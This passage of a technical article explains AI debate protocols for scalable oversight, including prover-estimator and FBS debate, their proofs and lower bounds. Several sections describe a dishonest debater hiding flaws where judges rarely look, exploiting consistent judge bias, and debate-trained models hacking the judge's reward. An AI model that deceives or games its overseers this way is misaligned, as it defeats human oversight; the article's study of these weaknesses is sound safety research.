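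This works because Alice knows no more than Bob does about where the factor is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues turn the idea into a general guarantee using indistinguishability, a notion they adapt from work by Cynthia Dwork and others. Call the questions x, the true answers to the sub-claims g(x), and Bob's probabilities h(x). A test f looks at a question, a set of answers and Bob's probabilities, and returns a number between −1 and 1. Bob's probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth, up to δ, if every test in a given family satisfies

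|E[f(x, true answers, h(x))] − E[f(x, answers drawn from h(x), h(x))]| < δ.

The family contains all the small computations that Alice could use to choose a sub-claim and a direction. None of them gives a noticeably different average when real answers replace answers drawn from Bob's probabilities.

A weather forecaster who says 30% every day, where it rains three days in ten, does well by this standard against anyone who can't tell the days apart. Someone who always bets that 30% is too low gains 0.7 on rainy days and loses 0.3 on the others, for an average of zero. If the bettor can recognise clouds, the forecaster has to take clouds into account too.

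The proof uses this condition twice in each round. Alice's reward depends on the difference between the conclusion drawn from Bob's new probabilities and his old estimate. With the true answer placed between them, this difference has two parts:

- The first is the gap between the drawn conclusion and the true answer. If real answers to the sub-claims replaced the drawn ones, the aggregator would return the true answer and the gap would vanish. Alice can't notice the replacement, so she gains less than δ from this part.
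- The second is the gap between the true answer and Bob's old estimate. To profit from it, she would have to know which way he was wrong about the sub-claim she picked in the previous round. His probabilities in that round were indistinguishable from the truth too, so again she gains less than δ.

Over the whole debate her gains add up to roughly 2dδ, and Bob can make δ small enough to keep the total below any chosen η. Only the starting reward is left. She gets it when her answer matches a draw from Bob's first estimate, which on average happens about as often as her answer matches the truth. Her average payoff is therefore at most

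(the share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η.

None of this requires Alice's argument to be stable, or even that she know the answers to her own sub-claims. An honest Bob is protected too, because his average payoff can't fall below −1/ρ^(d+1) − η. He comes closest to this bound when Alice answers every question correctly, so his largest possible average loss is only slightly more than the small reward the rules give an honest opponent.

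### How the proof builds the estimator

The guarantee would be of little use if Bob needed exponentially more work to find suitable probabilities than Alice needed to lie. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that Bob has a reasonably small strategy by constructing one with online gradient descent, a standard method that adjusts a guess slightly after each mistake.

Once Alice's strategy is fixed, the construction starts with a Bob who treats all 2^q combinations of answers as equally likely. It then searches for a test that distinguishes his probabilities from the truth by at least δ. For example, if Alice's claims about the parser are true more often than he thinks, a test that singles out the parser can reveal this. The construction shifts probability towards the combinations that the test showed he underrated, rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1, and searches again. It stops when no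 such test remains.

A standard result about online gradient descent limits the average mistake over a long series of steps. Here every step starts from a mistake of at least δ, so the series has to end. The limit on its length doesn't depend on the number of questions or the size of Alice's neural network. To answer a question, the finished Bob repeats the recorded corrections in order, using Alice's own abilities to evaluate each test.

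He can be computed by a circuit of size

O(q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η²),

where n is the length of the question and each gate may consult Alice. The factor 2^(3q) comes from handling every combination of answers, and it allows only a few sub-claims per split. With five sub-claims it is 32,768. For a vote among 99 studies it is about 10⁸⁹. Wide votes make for stable arguments, but this proof gives Bob no feasible way to handle them in a single split.

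Adding depth also enlarges Bob's circuit more than the formula suggests. To be useful, η has to be smaller than Alice's floor, which shrinks by a factor of ρ with each level, so 1/η² grows by a factor of ρ². The number of claims at the bottom grows by a factor of q. Bob's circuit therefore grows more slowly than the full argument only if ρ² is less than q. A unanimous vote among five, with a ρ of 5/3, meets this condition. A two-thirds majority, with a ρ of about 4, meets it only with more than sixteen sub-claims, and an AND of true claims never does.

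Even where it does, the constants are prohibitively large. For the release with sixteen functions, an η of 1% of Alice's floor gives about 2.7 trillion gates per bit of the question, not counting the unknown constant hidden in the O. Bob could just check the sixteen functions. The formula is useful for showing how the upper limit grows, though a better construction might lower that limit. In 2025 Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether every such estimator has to be large.

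The construction is also only an argument that Bob exists. Nobody could carry it out, because each correction compares his probabilities with the true answers, and getting those for obfuscated claims takes exponential computation. In the discussion below Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Jacob Pfau asked Barnes whether she doubted the result because the mere existence of small estimators was too weak to matter in practice. She based her answer on the examples the protocol didn't solve, so the discussion didn't settle his question.

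In practice, Bob has to learn his strategy by playing during training. Guan and Hou were the first to try this from end to end with language models, in *When Debate Fails*. To get the probabilities, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking a model whether each step of an argument seems true, then measuring its confidence by the probabilities it gives to the possible replies or by how often repeated samples agree.

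### Averages over questions and a fixed opponent

Bob's guarantee is narrower than Alice's because it holds only on average over questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe the payoff as correlated with correctness, rather than as a verdict on a single question.

Bob's strategy is also tailored to one particular Alice, because the tests he has to withstand depend on how she splits claims and picks among them. If she learns to recognise something new, such as which of her components are usually faulty, previously safe probabilities can lose him points. Li and colleagues later removed both restrictions with a different protocol.

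Despite these limits, Theorem 6.2 of the 2026 revision puts a lower bound on Alice's accuracy after training if two conditions hold. First, nearly every question must have a stable argument that Alice can find and whose sub-claims she can answer. Second, training must end close to an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds almost as well as possible. Alice then answers correctly with probability greater than 1 − 5ε, where ε is a tolerance chosen in advance. With ε at 1%, she is right on more than 95% of questions.

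In the proof, let F be the floor, 1/ρ^(d+1). Alice can score about F on average by always being honest. If she is wrong on a share γ of the questions, a good response by Bob limits her to (1 − γ)F + η. She would therefore do better by switching to honesty unless the difference, γF, is too small to count at the allowed precision. The theorem's conditions keep the terms that could offset this difference (η, the distance from a perfect equilibrium, and the effect of questions without a suitable argument) below 5εF in total, so γ is less than 5ε.

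All these quantities have to be small compared with F, which is hard to achieve in a deep debate. For ρ = 4 and d = 5, if an honest Alice scores −1 on one question, that cancels her total score from 4,096 others, so suitable arguments can be missing only very rarely. The incentive to be honest is also small. In the two-level debate, an Alice who is wrong on a fifth of the questions scores up to 1/80, while a fully honest Alice scores 1/64. Training has to detect this difference of about 0.003 in scores that can range from −1 to 1.

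In principle, a developer could tell from Alice's average payoff whether training has worked, because Alice can reach the floor against a good Bob only if she is nearly always right. But if Bob is poorly trained, a high payoff may just mean that he is easy to beat.

### The error in the 2025 version

The June 2025 preprint by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras contained an error in its main theorem, so its proof of these guarantees was wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and joined the paper as authors for the July 2026 revision. According to a footnote in that revision, the error was in the definition of stability, which limited changes in conditional probabilities when it should have limited changes in marginal ones.

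A marginal probability is the chance that a sub-claim is true, with no assumptions about the others. A conditional probability is the chance that it is true given the answers to earlier sub-claims. In the 2025 protocol, Bob estimated the sub-claims in order, with a random draw settling each answer before he estimated the next. The debate then carried his conditional estimate into the next round.

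To see how this can go wrong, suppose Alice offers two sub-claims that depend on the same library version, so they are either both true or both false. Across many questions, each case occurs half the time, and neither player can tell which one applies. Bob describes this perfectly by giving the first sub-claim a 50% chance of being true and saying that the second always has the same answer as the first.

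If the draw makes the first sub-claim true, Bob has to give the second 100%. But the draw is a coin toss that reveals nothing about the library, so the second sub-claim is still true only half the time. Alice continues the debate on that sub-claim, says "too high", and exposes an average error of 0.5. If the draw makes the first sub-claim false, she says "too low" about an estimate of 0 and gains just as much. She gains either way without knowing anything Bob doesn't, although the 2025 proof was meant to rule this out. If the debate instead carries forward the marginal probability of 50%, she gains nothing by saying either "too high" or "too low".

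The 2025 proof had a related gap on the honest prover's side. The definition required Bob's estimates to be accurate after every possible series of earlier answers, but Alice could check them only along the one series drawn in the debate.

The 2025 proof for the prover also used a different argument. It focused on the last round in which Bob was off by more than a fixed ε, after which all his estimates were nearly right, and showed that Alice's reward in that round outweighed everything she could have lost earlier. This required the weights to grow steeply, by a factor of 4/(ε(1 − ρ)) per round. The 2026 proof uses a telescoping sum that counts Bob's errors at every level, so a factor of ρ is enough.

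| | June 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that stability limits | conditional probabilities | marginal probabilities |
| Size of ρ | below 1, for one fixed ε | 1 or more, for every ε |
| Growth of the weights per round | 4/(ε(1 − ρ)) | ρ |
| Honest prover's floor | (1 − ε) × (ε(1 − ρ)/4)^(d+1) | 1/ρ^(d+1) |
| Size of the estimator's circuit | O(q × 2^(2q) × n × d²/η²) | O(q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η²) |
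| Correct answers at equilibrium | more than 1 − 4ε | more than 1 − 5ε |

The two values of ρ measure different things. Suppose three true sub-claims are put to a majority vote and Bob is wrong about each by 10%. Under the 2025 definition, his error on each sub-claim had to stay within 10% whatever the earlier answers were. His errors could therefore rarely coincide, and the majority was wrong at most 2.8% of the time, so ρ is 0.28. The 2026 definition lets him make the errors occur in pairs, which makes the majority wrong 15% of the time, so ρ is 1.5.

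The honest prover is still better off under the 2026 formula. If the debate uses this vote at two levels, her floor rises from about 0.000005 under the 2025 formula to 0.30, because the weights no longer have to grow more than fiftyfold in every round. The estimator needs a larger circuit for the correction, by a factor of 2^q, which is 8 in this example and about a thousand with ten sub-claims.

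## A worst-case guarantee, and the limit on any protocol of its kind

In prover-estimator debate, Bob's guarantee holds only on average over questions, and he needs a strategy fitted to the particular Alice he faces. Li and colleagues designed FBS debate, named after fractional block sensitivity, which has neither restriction. Bob works out how Alice could have spread a lie over her sub-claims, then picks one of those sub-claims at random, rather than estimating whether anything is true. They also proved that no protocol can do much better if it uses human judgement only by asking questions.

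### How FBS debate runs

Before the debate, the players agree on an aggregator, a depth d and a limit ρ on how sensitive a split may be. Alice answers the original question yes or no. Each of the d levels then runs as follows:

1. Alice splits the claim in dispute into sub-claims and commits to a yes or no for each. If the aggregator doesn't turn these answers into the answer she is defending, she loses at once.
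2. Bob computes the sensitivity of the split at the answers Alice gave. If it is above ρ, she loses at once.
3. Otherwise Bob draws one sub-claim at random. His probabilities are the weights from the dual linear program, divided by their sum. The debate continues on that sub-claim, and Alice has to defend the answer she gave for it.

After the last level, a human judge answers the remaining claim. Alice wins if her answer matches the judge's.

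Bob can carry out step 2 without knowing which of her answers are true, because the calculation needs only the aggregator and the answers. He can also prove an objection by listing sensitive blocks with weights that add up to more than ρ.

Suppose the aggregator is a majority vote among 99 papers and ρ is 4. Alice then has to claim that at least 66 papers support her. If she claimed only 65, errors in 16 of them would reverse the result, and 65/16 is slightly more than ρ. If only 49 papers actually support her, she has to lie about at least 17 of the 66. Bob picks one of the 66 uniformly at random, so his chance of picking a lie is at least 17/66, or about 26%.

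Drawing sub-claims evenly isn't always best. In the database migration example, the dual weights make Bob's worst case as good as it can be, and they give him a 40% chance of checking the backup. If he drew evenly from the four sub-claims and only the one about the backup was false, he would find it 25% of the time.

These rules also deal with the false argument that 524,288,572,861 is prime. Alice's split into ten intervals has a sensitivity of 10, so she loses in the first round if the limit is 4. If the limit were 10, the debate would continue, and Bob would again have only one chance in a million.

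### Why an honest Alice always wins

Alice's guarantee requires a tree of splits that she can work out. She must be able to answer every sub-claim in the tree correctly, and the sensitivity of each split at the true answers must be at most ρ. Her strategy is to follow the tree, answering the original question and every sub-claim truthfully.

The honest debater starts each level with a true answer to defend. Her answers to the sub-claims are correct, so the aggregator returns the correct answer, which matches hers. The sensitivity is within the limit by assumption. Whichever sub-claim Bob picks, her answer to it is true, so she also starts the next level with a true answer. At the bottom level, the judge agrees with her. She therefore wins every time, even if Bob ignores the weights and picks the sub-claim he thinks is hardest for her.

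Her work also doesn't depend on what Bob does. If finding one split takes her time T_D and answering one sub-claim takes time T, she needs about d × (T_D + q × T) in total. With q = 99 sub-claims per split and d = 3 levels, she makes three splits and answers 297 sub-claims, although the full tree has 970,299 leaves.

### Why an honest Bob always has a chance

Now suppose Alice is defending a wrong answer, and call the set of sub-claims she has answered wrongly B. Bob doesn't know what is in B, but he can rely on three facts:

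- B isn't empty. If all her answers were correct, the aggregator would return the correct answer, and she would have failed the check in step 1.
- B is a sensitive block. Reversing her answers on B gives the true answers, and the aggregator then returns the correct answer instead of hers.
- The dual weights on any sensitive block add up to at least 1, while all the weights together add up to at most ρ. Bob therefore draws a sub-claim from B with probability at least 1/ρ.

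If he does, Alice enters the next level with another wrong answer to defend, and the same reasoning applies. After d levels, the probability is at least 1/ρ^d that Bob has caught her in a failed check or reached a leaf where the judge contradicts her.

The proof puts no limit on Alice's computing power. She may know Bob's probabilities in advance and invent each split after seeing which sub-claim he drew last. None of this helps her, because she has to commit to her answers before each draw. The proof also doesn't average over questions, so the guarantee holds for every wrong answer Alice could give. Bob's strategy is the same whatever strategy Alice uses, so Li and colleagues can describe honesty as dominant for both players.

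Bob's position can still become hopeless during a debate. For ρ = 4 and d = 3, his guaranteed chance starts at 1/64. It rises with each false sub-claim he draws, to 1/16, then 1/4, and finally 1, but drops to zero if he draws a true one that Alice can defend.

### How many runs it takes to catch a lie

With these values, an honest Bob facing a wrong answer may lose a single run with probability 63/64, so one verdict in Alice's favour is almost no evidence that she is right. The protocol becomes reliable only when the players run it many times and reject Alice's answer if she loses even once. This rule never rejects an honest Alice with a suitable argument, because she never loses. A majority vote over the runs would not work, because a liar can win most of them.

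The chance that a lie survives N runs is at most (63/64)^N, which first drops below 5% at N = 191. Each run ends with one question to a human, so 191 human answers are enough for 95% confidence, compared with 970,299 if people checked every leaf. The table gives the same comparison for other depths, with ρ = 4 and 99 sub-claims per split.

| Depth | Bob's chance in one run | Runs for 95% confidence | Leaves in the full tree |
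|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 11 | 99 |
| 3 | 1 in 64 | 191 | 970,299 |
| 5 | 1 in 1,024 | 3,067 | 9.5 billion |
| 10 | 1 in about a million | 3.1 million | 9 × 10¹⁹ |

For arguments of this shape, the number of runs grows roughly as the 0.3 power of the number of leaves, so it has no upper limit but grows far more slowly than the argument. If all 99 sub-claims at each level must hold, ρ is 99 and the saving disappears. Three levels would then take about 2.9 million runs, three times the number of leaves, because random draws often repeat leaves already checked.

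Repetition also strengthens the incentive to be honest. In a single run, Alice may have only a 1/64 chance of losing if she lies. Over 191 runs, she still wins every run if she is honest, but if she lies, she wins all of them less than 5% of the time. If training rewards single runs, however, the incentive comes only from the small difference in her chance of winning each one.

### Comparison with prover-estimator debate

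Both protocols cover the same class of stable arguments and need on the order of ρ^d debates, but they differ in what they require of Bob.

| | Prover-estimator debate | FBS debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the sub-claim | Alice | Bob, at random |
| Equilibrium | Stackelberg, with Alice as leader | dominant strategies |
| Questions that Bob's guarantee covers | the average over a distribution | every single question |
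| Honest Alice with a stable argument | average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) | always wins |
| Honest Bob against a wrong answer | no guarantee on a single question | wins with probability at least 1/ρ^d |
| Cost of one debate | O(q × 2^(3q) × n × d³/η²) calls to Alice's abilities | d splits, d × q answers and d linear programs |
| Debates needed | about ρ^d before training gets a useful signal | about ρ^d × log n to make a missed lie very unlikely |
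| Correct argument above the limit | no guarantee, and the average payoff can be negative | loses at once |

The row on cost matters most for votes with many inputs. The proof for prover-estimator debate gives Bob no feasible strategy for a vote among 99 studies. In FBS debate he needs only a short formula, because the best weights for a majority vote are equal for all the studies that Alice counts in favour. Other aggregators can be harder, because the linear program has a constraint for every sensitive block and q sub-claims can form almost 2^q blocks. Bob therefore needs either few sub-claims or an aggregator with a simple structure.

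FBS debate is also easier for Alice, because she doesn't have to choose where to continue. UK AISI had pointed out that the honest prover in prover-estimator debate must estimate probabilities accurately to make that choice.

Li and colleagues say that training towards dominant strategies is much more stable and tractable in practice than training towards a Stackelberg equilibrium. This is plausible because Bob no longer has to adapt every time Alice changes, but their paper has no training experiment to support it.

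### Hiding a flaw where the judge seldom looks

Li and colleagues' lower bound shows that no protocol that only queries human judgement can find lies with far fewer questions.

Suppose that 66 of 99 papers support a claim and a judge has time to check only one. The judge may choose at random and may favour some papers over others. A liar who knows these preferences can plant errors in the 17 supporting papers that the judge is least likely to choose. The judge then has at most a 17/66 chance, or about 26%, of choosing one of those papers. At least 74% of the time, the judge sees nothing wrong even though the conclusion is now false. If each paper rests on another 99 claims of the same kind, the liar can do the same inside each faulty paper, and the chance of detection falls to at most 6.6%.

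Li and colleagues generalize this in a theorem that treats an honest Bob and the judge as one "checker". The checker sees the whole tree of sub-claims from the start and may talk to Alice as much as it likes. It may also ask up to m questions of human judgement, choosing each one after seeing the earlier answers. If every split in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ, then some change to the human answers reverses the conclusion but changes the probability that the checker accepts it by at most m/ρ^d.

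The proof compares two worlds. In one, Alice's argument is correct. In the other, the human answers on some block of leaves are different and her conclusion is wrong, but she behaves exactly as she would in the first world. The checker can notice a difference only if it asks about a leaf in that block. The proof finds a suitable block as follows:

1. For each leaf, write down the probability that the checker asks about it in the world where Alice is right. These probabilities add up to at most m.
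2. Take the best fractional packing of sensitive blocks for the whole tree, and call its total weight R. Draw a block with probability proportional to its weight. The blocks containing any given leaf have a total weight of at most 1, so each leaf is in the drawn block with probability at most 1/R.
3. On average, then, at most m/R of the checker's questions fall in the drawn block. At least one block does no worse than this average.
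4. Change the human answers on that block. The conclusion reverses, and the checker has a chance of at most m/R of noticing.

It remains to show that R is at least ρ^d. At the top level, the same averaging argument finds a sensitive block of sub-claims that receives at most 1/ρ of the checker's attention. Each of those sub-claims also contains a sensitive block, which receives at most 1/ρ of the attention given to that sub-claim. After d levels, the liar has found a set of leaves that receives at most 1/ρ^d of the attention and still reverses the conclusion.

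A checker that errs with probability at most ε in both worlds therefore needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d questions. For ρ = 4 and d = 3, a checker that never rejects an honest Alice and catches 95% of lies needs at least 61 questions. FBS debate uses at most 191, so a better protocol could save at most about two thirds of them at this level of confidence.

The mathematics behind the bound predates work on debate protocols. In *Quantum Certificate Complexity* (2008), Scott Aaronson studied a verifier who knows what an input is supposed to be and checks it with random queries. The verifier must query inside every sensitive block with probability at least one half. Li and colleagues note that Bob's dual linear program is essentially the same measure as Aaronson's.

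Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan (2013), in *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures*, worked out how such measures multiply when one function feeds into another. They also found that a simpler measure, the number of non-overlapping sensitive blocks, can grow faster than its value for a single function suggests. For one function of six inputs this number is 4, but when the function is nested in itself many times, the number grows by a factor of about 4.5 per level. Blocks can share a sub-claim without overlapping once each sub-claim can fail in several separate ways. A debate designer who assumed a factor of 4 per level would overestimate Bob's chance in deep debates, by a factor of about three over ten levels.

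### What the limit counts

The bound is compatible with *Debate is efficient with your time*, in which Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that a judge needs to read only a logarithmic number of bits. The debaters in that result have unlimited computing power, so Bob finds the flaw himself and the judge only confirms it. Li and colleagues also count Bob's search. If he uses a learned model of human judgement to test sub-claims in private, each prediction counts as a question.

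A designer can therefore shift work between people and Bob but can't eliminate it. Under the 2023 transcript protocol, the judge would need only one human answer for the same tree, but the debaters would need time proportional to the number of leaves, q^d. FBS debate reduces the total work to about ρ^d, and on a tree where every split has sensitivity ρ, no protocol of this kind can reduce it much further.

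No protocol in this framework can put a fixed limit on the honest side's workload if an opponent's claim can lead to arguments of unlimited depth with a sensitivity above 1, or to splits of unlimited sensitivity. A designer can keep the workload down only by limiting the sensitivity ρ and the depth d in advance. Depth does no harm if ρ is exactly 1, as in an argument by counterexample, because 1^d is still 1.

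The theorem assumes that each leaf is a different question. If 1,000 sub-claims all depended only on whether the same laboratory calibrated its equipment, one answer would settle them, however sensitive the argument looked. The theorem also applies to a fixed tree, so Alice can still look for a more stable argument for the same conclusion.

*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves a related result for the case of a single AI system. When a computation queries a random oracle, a black box whose answers follow no pattern, no prover can convince a verifier of the result with a short proof, even if the two can interact and the verifier only has to resist liars with limited computing power.

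### When the only correct argument is a sensitive one

The limit on ρ protects Bob but makes some honest Alices lose. Suppose 50 of 99 papers support Alice's claim, so the claim is true, and she reports this accurately. Her split has a sensitivity of 50, so with a limit of 4, Bob objects and she loses before anyone has checked a paper. Both players have followed the rules and said nothing false, yet her chance of winning is zero, the worst payoff the rules allow.

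Li and colleagues consider the restriction natural because they think people should be very suspicious of an argument that depends on fuzzy human judgements and collapses if any one of those judgements is wrong. That is a good reason to distrust a 50-to-49 majority among papers of mixed quality, but a weaker one when each paper is easy to check, because Bob and the judge could check all 50. Alice loses in that case because of where the designer set the limit, and the lower bound doesn't require her to lose.

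Raising the limit on sensitivity greatly increases the number of runs needed. If all three levels allow a sensitivity of 50, Bob's chance in one run falls to 1 in 125,000, and 95% confidence takes about 374,000 runs. But the proof multiplies one factor for each level, so the limit could also differ between levels. With a limit of 50 at one level and 4 at the other two, the product is 800 and about 2,400 runs are enough. An honest Alice could then use one highly sensitive step without every other debate needing hundreds of thousands of runs.

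A strict limit can even reward lying about a true conclusion. Suppose the debate about the papers has only one level. If Alice tells the truth about the 50 papers, she is certain to lose. If she claims that 66 papers support her, she passes both checks and wins whenever Bob draws one of the 50 true supporters, which happens 76% of the time. Honesty is therefore dominant for Alice only if she has an honest argument within the limit. Repeating the debate removes most of the incentive to lie, since her chance of getting through eleven runs is below 5%, but she then almost certainly loses whether she lies or not.

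In the July 2026 revision of the prover-estimator paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues asked whether the stability condition was necessary. The lower bound answers much of that question. A protocol can accept sensitive arguments, but if it only questions human judges, the honest side has to do extra work to support them.

### Two possible ways past the limit

The lower bound depends on treating human judgement as a black box. In the proof, the liar may change the answers on any block of leaves, and the other answers do not reveal the change. If human answers followed a known pattern, a wrong answer could be detectable from the others.

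Chen and colleagues show how much it would help if the oracle followed an extreme pattern, which they take to be a low-degree polynomial over a finite number system. A single prover commits to two polynomials, G for the questions in its computation and F for the answers, and proves that the computation gives the claimed result if F is right. The verifier then picks a random point u, asks the oracle one question, G(u), and checks that the answer equals F(u). If any answer in the computation is false, F differs from the polynomial that gives the true answers. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 can agree at no more than 1,000 points, so if there are a million points to choose from, this check catches the false answer at least 99.9% of the time. The guarantee holds only against provers with limited computing power.

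Nobody can ask a person such a question, because a random point in the number system usually doesn't correspond to any question in words. Chen and colleagues suggest databases as a better fit, since anyone can extend a table of entries into a polynomial. But the value at a new point can depend on every entry, so the verifier needs a trustworthy source that has already processed the whole database. They present the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn. Li and colleagues think it implausible that the classical methods will carry over to human judgement, because this would mean reading the "code" that produces that judgement. They leave open that some milder assumption might work.

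Chen and colleagues' other result doesn't get past the limit, because computations that tolerate a small share of wrong answers already have low sensitivity.

Li and colleagues' other suggestion is to use Bob's own ability to solve problems. In FBS debate he only has to understand the structure of Alice's argument, and he draws at random even if he can see which sub-claim is false. He may also have hunches, for instance that faults in this kind of software are usually in the parser. He could toss a coin before each run to decide whether to follow the weights or his own judgement, which would let him use what he knows and still keep a guarantee. For ρ = 4 and d = 3, this halves his guaranteed chance of reaching the flaw to 1/128. But if his judgement alone would lead him to the flaw one time in ten, his total chance rises to almost 6%, and about 51 runs are enough instead of 191.

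This helps only when Bob knows something about where the flaw is, and with an obfuscated argument he doesn't. Li and colleagues hope that a protocol could instead exploit Alice's own computational limits. Prover-estimator debate already does this to some extent, because Bob's probabilities only have to withstand tests that Alice can carry out, but its rewards still shrink with ρ^d. UK AISI has asked whether a new protocol could bring back counterarguments, as in the original debate game, without letting obfuscated arguments back in. In FBS debate, Bob never makes an argument of his own, so he cannot explain to the judge why he thinks Alice is wrong.

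## What happens when the debaters' knowledge or the judge's answers fall short

Prover-estimator debate and FBS debate both protect honest debaters who have stable arguments from obfuscation. But the absence of obfuscated arguments is only one of three key assumptions in Buhl and colleagues' safety case sketch, which describes how a developer could argue that a research agent trained through debate won't sabotage the AI company it works for. The other two are that the debaters try out their best strategies during training instead of holding some back, and that human answers reliably reward correct claims.

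The sketch compares the agent with an imaginary process called M, which expands every argument and counterargument and asks a judge about every branch. M would be impractical to run. The developer has to show that the agent's answers agree with M's, apart from small errors, and that M's answers are mostly true. Theorems about debate protocols help show that the agent's answers agree with M's, as long as the debaters know enough. Whether M's answers are true depends largely on the judge.

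### An honest prover who can't answer her own sub-claims

Both protocols guarantee an honest Alice a minimum only if she can answer every sub-claim in her own argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this condition A-provability.

Suppose the question is whether 524,288,572,861 is composite. Alice knows from a quick test that it is, but can't find a factor. In FBS debate she could split her claim into ten, one for each interval that might contain a factor, and a single true sub-claim would be enough. She has to answer yes or no for each interval, with at least one yes, and the rules don't let her say that one of the ten contains a factor but she doesn't know which. If she guesses one interval, her split has a sensitivity of 1, so Bob can't object to it. But all of his weight falls on the interval she guessed, and she has to guess again inside it. After six rounds she wins about one run in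 a million, whereas if she knew the factor, she would win every time.

She would do better to argue from the test itself, because she can compute each of its few dozen steps. That argument is less stable, since every step has to hold, but she can defend all of it. So whether she can prove the conclusion depends on which argument she chooses as well as on whether she knows the conclusion.

In prover-estimator debate, the proof of Alice's minimum payoff no longer applies when she doesn't know the answer and has to guess whether Bob's estimate is too low or too high. Suppose the estimate is 50%. If she guesses wrong, Bob can switch to the truth, and she loses half the weight of the round with no error left to exploit. If she guesses right, Bob can still move his estimate the other way. He then has a larger error to defend, but Alice may be unable to find it among the new sub-claims.

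An honest Bob is safe in both protocols, because his guarantees hold even if the prover makes claims that nobody can answer. Training results are more vulnerable to questions on which Alice lacks a provable argument. For ρ = 4 and d = 5, the theorem guaranteeing accuracy above 95% requires that there be at most about 2.4 such questions per million.

One likely source of such gaps, according to Buhl and colleagues, is that a system may know some truths only through rules of thumb learned from many examples, with no step-by-step argument behind them. They see this mainly as a limit on which questions debate can answer.

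### Correct answers and honest answers

For such questions, UK AISI suggests aiming for a guarantee weaker than correctness, namely that the system at least gives its best guess. Existing theorems show that the prover is usually right at equilibrium if suitable arguments exist, but they don't cover what the debate will produce if no perfect answer is available.

Its first attempt to define honesty uses small circuits that have access to the debater's abilities. The debater counts as honest if no such circuit is more than about ε better than chance at telling correct runs of the debated computation from incorrect ones. An honest debater therefore has no usable knowledge of when it is wrong.

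Suppose someone asks Alice which of ten intervals contains the factor of a number she can't factor, and she picks one at random. She is wrong nine times out of ten, but she is honest under this definition because she can't compute which guesses are wrong. She would be dishonest if she called the number prime, because she could find that error with a quick test.

The definition still needs work. Suppose Alice always gives her best guess and is right on 99% of arithmetic questions but only 60% of history questions. A circuit that recognises the subject can predict her errors better than chance, so the definition, read literally, would classify her as dishonest. Letting her attach a probability to each answer might solve this.

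UK AISI hopes that guaranteeing honesty would require less stability and less computing power than guaranteeing correctness, but this is still a research question. Buhl and colleagues also suggest that aiming for honesty instead of correctness might allow a weaker stability assumption, although they define honesty in their sketch as giving correct answers.

### A prover who knows where the flaw is

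In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post, Gurkenglas asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theorem gives both players the same heuristics, as a shared set of functions they can call. In practice, this would mean using the same model, or similar ones, for both roles. When Gurkenglas said that the post didn't mention this assumption, Irving agreed that it should have been explicit; the researchers had taken it for granted for years.

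The false claim that 524,288,572,861 is prime shows how much the assumption matters. Bob knows the number is composite but not where the factor is, so he gives each of Alice's ten intervals a 90% chance of containing no factor. If Alice has learned that the factor is 524,287, she can pick the interval that contains it at every level and say that Bob's estimate is too high. His probabilities stay consistent, so she gains nothing on average until the last round. The judge then tests 524,287 and finds that it divides the number, although Bob had given a 99.9999% chance that it would not.

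Alice earns 0.999999 by leading the judge to the flaw in her own argument. With ρ = 10 and six levels, an honest prover is guaranteed at least one ten-millionth. This outcome doesn't contradict the theorem, because Bob's circuit in the proof can consult any ability that Alice uses, including her knowledge of the factor. But the theorem doesn't protect a real Bob who can't consult those abilities.

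Any guarantee that honest debaters can't be forced into arbitrarily bad positions requires Bob to know what Alice knows. Irving thinks Alice shouldn't be able to hide things from a similar Bob who can read her reasoning or see the same context. Using the same model isn't enough by itself, because if Alice plants a bug while writing a program, a fresh copy of her that sees only the finished program won't know where the bug is. Irving expects the result to fail if Alice is much stronger than Bob or a very different model, because she could then steer an argument in ways he can't defend against.

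FBS debate depends much less on this, because Li and colleagues' proof allows for an Alice who knows everything. Bob still relies on the judge to recognise a false claim at the end.

### Questions that judges consistently get wrong

Both protocols treat the judge's final answer as the truth, so if people consistently get a question wrong, the theorems describe what people would conclude rather than what is true.

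In FBS debate, a dishonest debater on either side can exploit the judge's mistakes. Suppose an honest Alice has a correct argument with 970,299 leaves, and the judge would get one of them wrong. A dishonest Bob who knows which one can reach it in three moves, and Alice loses without having said anything false. A dishonest Alice who needs 17 false claims among 66 papers can choose papers with a flaw that judges overlook. Bob still draws one of those 17 papers 26% of the time, but the judge sides with Alice.

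Random mistakes are easier to deal with. If a judge gets 1% of questions wrong at random, an honest Alice completes 191 runs without a loss only about 15% of the time. Putting each question to three independent people and taking the majority answer raises this to about 94%. But adding people doesn't help if they all make the same mistake.

Charlie Steiner raised the problem of consistent bias in the same 2025 discussion, with the example of judges who believe cheerful claims and doubt gloomy ones. Suppose Bob correctly gives a software release a 10% chance of handling bad input well. Alice says this is too low. She splits the claim into two cheerfully worded ones, both of which must hold, and judges accept each of them 90% of the time. Bob has two options:

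- He can keep his honest estimates. Alice then disputes one of the claims in the final round and gains about 0.8 on average when the judge accepts it.
- He can predict the judges and give each claim 90%. These probabilities imply at least an 80% chance for the release, so Alice gains at least 0.7 times the weight of the round.

It also doesn't help Bob to predict the judges' answers from the start. If he opens with 80%, Alice can say "too high" and word the same two claims pessimistically. He has to give his estimate before he sees her wording, so she can exploit any estimate he gives.

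Irving accepted that this is a serious problem. Biased answers can make the full process M unsafe, whether or not debate training reproduces it. Irving was particularly concerned about automated safety research, because many organisations plan to oversee it with such methods and people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

Low error rates on ordinary questions offer little reassurance, because training selects for the cases where errors occur. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that this pressure concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), players trained through debate with current models exploit the judge by default, unless developers add restrictions on them.

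### How far rhetoric and prior beliefs move judges

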